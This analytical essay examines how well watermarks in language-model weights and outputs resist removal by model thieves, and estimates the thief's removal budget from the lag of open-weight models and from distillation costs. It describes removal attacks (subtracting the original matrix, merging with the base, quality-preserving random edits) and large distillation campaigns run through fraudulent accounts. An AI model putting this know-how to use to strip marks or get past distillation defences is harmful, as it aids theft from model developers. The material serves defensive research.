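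*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) hides the mark in a part that every model needs, the matrix that turns the network's internal state into token scores. A thief can't delete this matrix, and relearning it takes a lot of training. After Bakshi and colleagues reset the matrix and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was still 352, against 15 for the marked model. But anyone with the original matrix can subtract it from the marked one and recover the mark. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say that their method doesn't apply to models whose original weights are already public. Even a public base model that is only close to the original would probably give the thief a much better starting point for relearning the matrix than a reset one.

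Abdalla and Vershynin try to protect the unmarked token probabilities by making them hard to compute. They draw the noise from a mixture of distributions, so that recovering these probabilities from the marked ones requires solving a statistical problem that researchers believe is intractable. This is more convincing than assuming that the adversary has no better guess. But an adversary who has the original model can calculate the unmarked probabilities directly, without solving the problem.

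### Changes outside the last layer

The proof that the owner can detect the mark from text is also limited to adversaries who change only the biases of the last layer, whereas a thief would normally fine-tune much more of the network. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an adversary who succeeded with other changes could use the resulting model to learn how to change the biases alone, but they leave a proof to future work.

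The text must also contain enough distinct tokens, and the model must have spread its probability roughly evenly over the plausible choices at a fair share of them. Abdalla and Vershynin call the evidence "partially rigorous" because some of the assumptions are hard to verify.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the scheme outside the proof's scope by fine-tuning a marked Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, which many users do without intending to remove a mark. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector still identified 97% of the model's news-style texts but only 71% of its replies to instructions. They also warn that the noise favours the same tokens in every context, so an adversary could work out which ones.

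### The impossibility result for text

However, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks in a model's output are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without seriously lowering quality. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge how well a text answers the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and that can eventually lead from any good answer to any other.

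Under these assumptions, an attacker can remove the watermark by replacing a few words, keeping the new version if it is no worse, and repeating this many times. The owner's detector must rarely flag innocent text, so most good answers don't carry the watermark, and the attacker eventually reaches one of them. The attacker needs neither the key nor a model as good as the watermarked one. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the attack left the average evidence for three watermarks too weak to be significant at the usual 5% level, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts.

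The proof stands, but its assumptions are demanding in practice, and a real attacker may not have the tools it requires. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could still match every altered text to its original after many rounds of edits, so the edits hadn't moved the texts very far from where they started. The best automatic judge of quality was also unreliable. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but this fell to about 10% once human reviewers had checked the quality.

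Zhang and colleagues treat marks in weights as a separate problem, and their theorem doesn't settle it. A thief who wanted to copy the attack would have to make many small changes to a model and test its quality after each one, and nobody has shown that these changes would remove the mark.

Two of their ideas do apply to weights. First, they define quality by function, so a student who wants to hide the source of an essay can hand in any other essay that would get the same grade, not just a paraphrase. Second, a sound detector has to leave most good results unflagged. For a model thief, a good open-weight model is one of these unflagged results, and the thief doesn't have to search for it. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker on text must be much weaker than the marked model, since otherwise it could answer the prompt itself.

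### Later marks in open weights

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the existing open-weight watermarks it examined reliably survived common modifications such as fine-tuning and merging, which blends the weights of two models. Later schemes last longer, but their durability comes from training, and they have no comparable proof of unremovability.

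Xue and colleagues' method, OpenMark, trains a small second network alongside the marked model to select which tokens the mark should favour. The owner therefore tests for a pattern that the model has been able to learn. The training also penalises weights if a small change to them would erase the mark. Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark with an earlier method, which trains a model to imitate a watermarked teacher. For the comparison, they blended marked versions of LLaMA-3-8B with the unmarked original and set the detectors to flag 1% of texts without the mark.

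| Share of the original in the blend | OpenMark: texts detected | OpenMark: perplexity | Earlier method: texts detected | Earlier method: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 4.2 | 83% | 4.9 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.1 | 39% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 28% | 4.0 | 12% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 6% | 3.8 | 3% | 3.6 |

OpenMark holds up better in every blend. But with both methods, perplexity improves as the mark weakens, the opposite of the trade-off Christ and colleagues proved for an adversary who doesn't know the original. Xue and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the original private, and they accept that no mark in the weights can survive unlimited modification. A thief who blended a fine-tuned model with its public base would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the blend would also lose some of what the fine-tuning added.

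In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) train a mark against this kind of attack. At every training step they blend the model with its unmarked base and adjust the weights so that the blend still carries the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. They found that merging with the unmarked base is in most cases the hardest test for a mark. The training can make a thief use a larger share of the base, but it can't help once the share reaches 100%, because the thief is then running the public model.

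## How far open-weight models trail and what the lead is worth

A thief who runs an open-weight model instead of a stolen one gives up whatever the stolen model does better. The loss depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. On a general index of ability, the best open-weight models currently trail by about three months. The gap is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, and on tests that developers can't see in advance.

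### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score, find the day when a closed model first reached it, and count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the index puts old and new models on the same scale.

On December 3, 2026, the leading closed model on this index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, on September 1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier.

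When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. It grew to 93 because 29 days went by without a better open-weight model. Let *s*(*t*) be the best open-weight score on day *t*, and let *T*(*s*) be the first day on which a closed model scored at least *s*. The lag is

$$L(t) = t - T(s(t)).$$

While the open-weight record stands, *T* doesn't change and the lag grows by a day each day. A new record usually matches a more recent closed model, which moves *T* forward and immediately shortens the lag. Suppose the next open-weight leader comes out on February 4, 2027 and, like Kimi, is 64 days behind at release. The lag will have grown to 156 days by then and will drop back to 64. It would average 110 days over those three months, so a lag measured at release makes open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

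Lags at release have also varied a lot. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 (the predecessor of K3.1 Pro) and 175 for Ergo.

A new closed model widens the gap in points without changing the lag in time. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, the record stood at 169 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174. That put every existing open-weight model another five points behind.

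### Why other measures give longer lags

Epoch AI calculated open-weight models' lag on its index for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average of four months. The average includes the weeks between open-weight records, when the lag grows, so it should be longer than a typical lag at release.

The estimate is generous to open-weight models in another respect. Scores on the index are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

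The lag also depends on the subject. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack by itself, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

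Epoch AI estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 trails closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). According to Mantell and Stewart, it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

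The two estimates differ partly because AISI counted back from the release of each open-weight model, whereas Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was already in use by August 21, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it, so at least eight weeks of its lag built up after release. Measured at release, the lag would have been about five months or less, which is within AISI's range.

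A lag in months can also understate how much better the closed models are. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the general index at release, but in a British and American assessment of its hacking ability, it scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tests whether a model can develop a complete attack from a known flaw.

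AISI placed GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind closed models, but CAISI, its US counterpart, called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. Both can be right, because AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in capability ever in April 2026, when two new closed models appeared. Two months later, GLM-5.2 was still at the level from before those jumps.

### Tests that developers can't see

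The longest lags come from *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks. For most of them, the study sets a threshold every five percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025.

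On nine public benchmarks, whose questions developers can get hold of, the gap was 4–6 months. On eight private ones, it was 8–10 months.

Even the public figure is longer than Kimi's lag, and the study's method may be one reason. When an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the study also counts the lower ones, which closed models passed long before. Raschka's method uses only the model's final score.

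The study used the same method for public and private benchmarks, so the method doesn't explain the difference in results. The difference suggests that developers of open-weight models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can easily raise a public score by building practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

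Some of the gap on private benchmarks may not be real. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host with a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in the private benchmark FrontierMath, which could only have helped closed models. Testers also usually try more closed models than open-weight ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck.

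The gap may nevertheless be even larger in real work, though the study presents this as speculation. There is some supporting evidence from Epoch AI, whose researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, where closed models did best. The test was small, with only one attempt per model at each task. Still, a thief whose customers want a model for real work has more reason to trust the private figure than the public one.

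| Source | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

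### Closed models that nobody can buy yet

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that are already on sale. Developers finish training a model well before they release it, and they may never release their best one. A thief with access to a company's servers could take a model that isn't in any of the comparisons.

Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. For Claude Fable 5, they estimate a delay of 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. If open-weight models catch up with Claude Fable 5 three months after its release, a thief who took the model file on the day training ended would have a lead of almost seven months.

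### Is the gap closing?

The evidence conflicts on whether open-weight models are catching up. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later estimated four. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks another index from Artificial Analysis, shows the gap shrinking from almost ten months when DeepSeek V3 was released to about two to three and a half months.

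DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart. One trend therefore starts when the gap was widest and the other starts weeks away, when it was narrowest, which shows how much a single release can change the gap.

Cloutier and colleagues think that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer makes an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, and moves ahead. Others then work out how it was done, partly through distillation, and catch up. By their measurements, the time needed to catch up with the first closed model of each cycle has roughly halved from one cycle to the next, and was 4.8 to 6 months in the latest. Three cycles are thin evidence for a forecast. An owner who wants a watermark to last for years can't assume that the gap will stay the same.

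### From months to money

A thief's budget for removing the watermark depends on how much more the stolen model is worth than the alternative, so the lag has to be converted into money. Prices allow a rough conversion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, the best open-weight model cost 60% as much to use as the closed leader and scored three points lower on a general index.

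Suppose a thief could earn $7.5 million a month by selling access to the stolen model at the leader's price. Selling the same amount of use of an open-weight model at 60% of that price would bring in $4.5 million. If the two models cost the same to run, the lead is worth $3 million a month. These dollar amounts are invented. The thief might also have to discount the stolen model, which would make the lead worth less.

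A three-month lead is then worth $9 million and an eight-month lead $24 million. Removing the watermark also takes time, during which the thief can earn money from the open-weight model but not from the lead. If removal takes one month of a three-month lead, the remaining two months are worth $6 million.

Let *m* be the value of the lead per month, *L* its remaining length, and *τ* the time that removal takes. If the expected loss from tracing is too high for the thief to run the marked model, and adopting the open-weight model costs nothing extra, the removal budget is

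$$R^* = m(L - \tau) - d,$$

where *d* is the damage from removal, as before. If there is none, the budgets are as follows:

| Remaining lead | Value of the lead | Budget if removal takes one month | Budget if removal takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $9 million | $6 million | nothing |
| 8 months | $24 million | $21 million | $15 million |

This thief has to finish before someone else publishes an equally good model, so a slow attack can be worthless even if the computing is free and the cleaned model is as good as the original. Running time matters for a different reason in the one-hour test.

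The table also shows that, because benchmarks disagree, an owner could underestimate what a thief would spend to remove a mark. If the owner assumes a three-month lead from a public index, but the lead in real work is eight months, a thief whose attack takes one month will be willing to spend $21 million instead of $6 million. A mark that costs $10 million to remove would stop the thief if the lead were three months, but not if it were eight.

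### How much of the lead remains

In the formula, *L* is how long the stolen model will stay ahead, which a measured lag doesn't show directly. *How far behind are open models?* calls the measured lag backward-looking because it is the time since closed models were at today's open-weight level. The forward-looking lag is the time until open-weight models reach today's closed level, and nobody can measure it until they do.

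Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of open-weight models on the Progress Index from September 1 to November 4. Someone who stole it on the first day would have had a 64-day lead, worth about $6.3 million at $3 million a month. Someone who stole it on October 20 would have had a 15-day lead, worth $1.5 million, and could have lost all of that if removing the watermark took 15 days. From November 4, the stolen model would have given neither thief any advantage in general ability over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

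The thief has to decide how much to spend on removal before knowing when the next open-weight model will be released. If the release comes during the removal, the money already spent is lost. A cautious thief would therefore spend less than the average lead would justify, or choose a faster attack even if it costs more or does more damage to the model.

### When the months are not worth the same

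A stolen model's lead is often not worth the same amount every month, because the stolen file stays the same while closed models improve. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a new model every 51 days on average. A thief who sells access to the best model available may therefore have only a few weeks before customers can buy a better one legally. After that, the stolen model still beats the open-weight ones, but the thief probably can't charge as much for it.

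Suppose the lead is worth $5 million in the first month, $3 million in the second and $1 million in the third. The total is still $9 million, but if removing the watermark takes the first month, $4 million is left instead of $6 million. The same amount is left if the thief's extra earnings grow from the day of launch as customers arrive, from $1 million to $3 million to $5 million, because a month's delay cuts off the last and most valuable month.

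The value of a lead can also change suddenly when a model becomes good enough for a task. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes a market in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and the cost of a task falls steeply once an open-weight model can do it. A customer who only needs that task then has little reason to pay extra for a stronger model. One reader of the LessWrong study similarly said that an older model is good enough for an experienced developer who wants to check the code anyway.

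Mozilla estimates the task lengths at which a closed model's lead over open-weight models matters. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Either model will do for tasks under eight hours and neither is good enough for tasks over twelve, so the lead matters mainly for tasks in between. These figures date from when Claude Opus 4.6 led the measurement, and newer models have surely moved both limits. But a thief whose customers have only short tasks would gain little from the lead, even if it lasted eight months.

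Other comparisons in the Mozilla report are just as uneven. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding, where developers vote on websites without knowing which model built them. On a test of completing jobs in a computer terminal, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for a leading closed model. It did worse in professional knowledge work, trailing Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

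A thief who sells website code would lose nothing by using Kimi K3, while one who serves law firms might lose many customers. For some thieves, a small gap in ability can be worth a great deal. The monthly value therefore has to be estimated from what a particular thief wants to do with the model, since an average over benchmarks can be badly wrong.

There is good evidence that many customers accept open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight. This ranking covers only OpenRouter's traffic, and its users may be unusually sensitive to price.

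### What the open-weight model costs the thief

An open-weight model is free to download but can be expensive to use. That expense counts toward the removal budget only if the thief would avoid it by using the stolen model. For example, a stolen model that already does the job well may need no further training, while the thief would have to fine-tune the open-weight one, test it and connect it to other software. If this adaptation costs $500,000, the stolen model is worth $500,000 more by comparison.

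In many cases, however, stealing a model only postpones the expense of adapting an open-weight one. A thief who plans to stay in business will have to move to a newer open-weight model once the stolen model's lead is gone. A thief who runs an open-weight model while removing the watermark from the stolen one pays for the adaptation anyway.

Licence terms can also make open-weight models less attractive. Epoch AI's list includes open-weight models without restrictions, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and others with limits on their use, such as Google's Gemma 4. One early model, Baichuan-7B, is for non-commercial use only. A thief may not care about a licence, but breaking it brings a legal risk that counts against the open-weight alternative. The thief can often avoid that risk by choosing another model. Moonshot promised an open licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's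 Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

Hosting is usually the biggest expense. Franzen gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro as 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a common way to save space, the file takes up 1.5 terabytes, so the thief needs at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. A stolen model of the same size needs just as many. If hosting either model costs $2 million a month, the cost cancels out and the lead is still worth $3 million a month.

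Surveys of the difficulties with open-weight models can be misleading here. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, 24% maintenance, and 23% complex deployment. These are reasons for a legitimate company to pay for a closed model and let its developer do the work, but a thief who runs stolen weights has the same difficulties. The difficulty of fine-tuning or customising open-weight models, which 18% named, is more relevant because a stolen model may not need either.

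Hosting costs don't cancel out if the stolen and open-weight models differ in size. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight models that run on a single server scored about ten points below the top of the index, and the best that run on a single processor scored 23 points below. A thief with so little hardware can only run open-weight models much worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but may not be able to run a large stolen model either.

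A stolen model can cost more to host than an open-weight one because the thief has to keep it secret. Many companies rent out open-weight models, so the thief could use one without owning any processors. When AISI compared prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. A reputable host is unlikely to knowingly run a stolen model, so the thief may have to buy hardware or rent it under a false name. The thief also can't ask the developer for help if something breaks.

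If this raises the cost of hosting the stolen model from $2 million to $2.5 million a month, the lead is worth only $2.5 million a month, or $7.5 million over three months. If removing the watermark takes the first month, leaving two months of the lead, the thief would spend at most $5 million on removal.

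## Distillation as a cheaper route to similar capability

A thief who wants a better model than the best free download can distil a closed model (the teacher) into another model (the student), which requires only paid access to the teacher's answers. In the earlier example, the thief would spend no more on removing a watermark than the $3 million price of a distilled model, but that figure was made up for illustration. Reports of large distillation campaigns in 2026 allow a rough estimate of the real price.

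### Distilling the stolen model instead

A thief who distills the stolen model, hoping that the student won't inherit the watermark, is attempting removal, and will do this only if the removal budget covers the cost. Distilling a public service into an equally good model is an alternative to removal, so its cost limits that budget. If it costs $5 million, a rational thief won't spend more than $5 million on removal.

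A stolen model is also a better teacher than a public service. Distillation originally meant training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible answers. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies don't give customers these probabilities, so a student of a public service learns from finished text. A thief with the weights can calculate the probabilities and read the model's full reasoning, which companies now usually hide or summarise. The company also can't cut off the thief's access, and many defences against distillation run on its servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy.

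### The reported campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China, but Chinese developers have reached them through proxy services that resell access from large pools of fake accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore benefit from the teacher's later improvements, which a stolen file doesn't include.

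Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated June 10. According to Reuters, it wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), put Alibaba's exchanges from May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

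The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say the Chinese government was likely aware.

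All these figures come from a competitor of the accused companies or from that competitor's government. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that Anthropic's counts are allegations that have not been independently verified. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

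The counts may also overstate how much material went into training. Anthropic reports that Z.ai used most of one batch of 3 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own software for training models.

### What the answers cost

Lambert assumed 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150–400 billion tokens by February. At $25 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost $3.75–10 million.

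The $25 price is an assumption, since the agencies list several Claude models among Moonshot's teachers and their prices differ. At $15, the range would be $2.25–6 million. The companies may also have paid less than the list price. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and Anthropic found that proxy services opened accounts with stolen credit cards. But the estimate leaves out the tokens that the customer sends, which the customer also pays for. In a long task, each new request may repeat much of the earlier conversation.

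The same assumptions give very different costs for the campaigns that Anthropic has described:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February | 150,000 | under $0.1 million |
| Moonshot | reported in February | 3.4 million | $0.9–2.1 million |
| MiniMax | reported in February | 13 million | $3.3–8.1 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | $0.1–0.3 million |
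| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | $7–18 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | $38–94 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | $6–14 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | $0.9–2.1 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $3.0–7.6 million |

Alibaba's later campaign would have cost about ten times Lambert's estimate for the other two companies. The length of its exchanges is unknown, so this figure could be far off, but distilling on this scale can clearly cost more than $10 million.

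A thief may need far fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic's own experiments produced significant gains in areas such as coding with fewer. Its August risk report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even if each transcript contained 100 exchanges, the answers would cost only $250,000–625,000. Lambert gives a similar benchmark from Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. One of its training sets had 20 billion tokens of a kind that developers can collect from a stronger model. At the same price, those tokens would cost $500,000.

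### What the estimate leaves out

The student has to start as a reasonably capable model. A thief can download one, so a distilled model will usually be an open-weight model with extra training. A thief should pay for that training only if the improvement is worth more than the training costs. Suppose the stolen model's lead over the open-weight one is worth $3 million a month, as in the earlier calculation, and distillation would close half of the gap. The improvement is then worth $1.5 million a month. Distillation that costs $5 million would not be worthwhile over three months, when the improvement is worth $4.5 million, but it would be over eight months, when the improvement is worth $12 million.

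The thief also needs prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) treats the number of different prompts as a separate limit on an attacker because good prompts are costly to produce on a large scale. A company with many users can take prompts from their conversations, but a thief who is just starting a business has no customers to copy from. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations to Claude, while SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude.

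Training the student on the answers is probably cheap by comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for each active parameter (each weight that the model uses to process a token) and each token. If the student has 50 billion active parameters, one pass through 400 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) = 1.2 \times 10^{23}$$

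operations. A processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 83,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $167,000, under 2% of the $10 million for the answers. Several passes and some failed attempts could raise the cost considerably without making it the main expense.

Reinforcement learning could cost much more. The student attempts difficult problems many times, and the training makes its successful approaches more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) call this the most computing-intensive stage after a model's initial training. They found that small models did best at mathematics when distillation came before reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that most of the computing goes into generating the student's own attempts, which the teacher's answers can't replace. A thief who skips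 this stage will probably get a worse model.

A distiller could also lose access halfway through collecting answers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A small group with a few dozen accounts might have no other accounts to move to, and an incomplete set of answers may not be worth training on.

So far, distillation seems to carry less legal risk than stealing weights. Distilling a competing model breaks the terms of service, but Lambert knew of no action against smaller developers who had done it. American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*. But Libon and colleagues mention that companies can put statistical watermarks in their models' answers to later identify models trained on those answers, so a thief who switches to a distilled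 model to avoid one watermark could end up with another.

The $3.75–10 million therefore covers only the answers, and a finished model costs more. The extra cost may be modest for a company that already has a training team and computing capacity. A thief who lacks both would have to build most of an AI laboratory, and will probably settle for an open-weight model instead.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

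DeepSeek's technical report for V3 put the cost of training the model at $5.6 million, but this may not mean that training from scratch is cheap. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

If V3 learned from models that cost far more to develop, then $5.6 million is only part of the cost of a distilled model and shouldn't be used to estimate the cost of training from scratch. In that case, an owner who used the figure as the retraining standard for judging watermark removal would set that standard too low.

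It is unclear how much the missing data would add. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have cost less than $100,000, or under 2% of the quoted $5.6 million. The 12.1 million exchanges in July would have cost about as much as the full quoted figure, but V3 had been out for a year and a half by then. Neither count shows what DeepSeek took from American models while it was developing V3.

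The agencies' list of teachers doesn't settle the matter, because its dates don't fit. They write that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, but most of the others were not:

| Model on the list | Release in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February |
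| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May |
| Grok 4 | July |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September |

DeepSeek can't have used any of these models to train the original V3 or R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The list would make more sense if it also covered later updates, since DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under both names, but the agencies don't explain the discrepancy. Their accusation that DeepSeek distilled American models may still be right, but most of the list isn't evidence of how DeepSeek built the original V3 and R1.

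### Core strategy or uneven help

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". But scale reflects how much the companies wanted the answers, or how cheaply they could get them, not how much the answers improved their models.

Lambert thinks that distillation helps unevenly. It can quickly and greatly improve a skill when a developer has no training methods of its own for it, and 150–400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model. But researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly make a student worse, so using them well is itself a research problem. Developers also still need their own reinforcement learning, and Lambert considers Chinese companies excellent at it. Lambert concludes that distillation isn't a crucial factor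 in what these companies achieve after a model's initial training.

Part of this argument is out of date. In February, Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and probably the work of a small team, but five months later Anthropic counted 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks. The point about reinforcement learning holds up better, although experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that distillation also makes later reinforcement learning more effective. If so, a company that is good at reinforcement learning may gain more from distillation.

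Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Interconnects, gives another reason to doubt the agencies' view. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and concluded that independent ones distil because they lack good training data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. Cutting off distillation would therefore be a temporary setback, mainly for the independents. But Anthropic's later reports accuse Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign known to Anthropic, and also name Xiaomi. Having other data evidently didn't stop large companies from distilling, though they might still cope better than the independents if distillation were cut off.

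White House science adviser Michael Kratsios took a position between these views in an April memorandum. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that these models don't reproduce the American models' full capabilities. In terms of the removal budget, a distilled model is cheap but leaves a value gap.

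Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation contributed, because they don't separate a company's own progress from what it gained by distilling. As SCSP writes, "Convergence does not establish causation". SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's general index shows Chinese models trailing American ones by about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025.

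This timing counts against the idea that distillation narrowed the gap. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that the agencies describe, which they date from late 2024, and the gap widened during them. However, earlier distillation may have gone undetected, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns.

### Defences that spoil the answers

The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. The altered answers are meant to be less useful for training a student model but still useful to customers. Studies from 2026 suggest this is hard to do.

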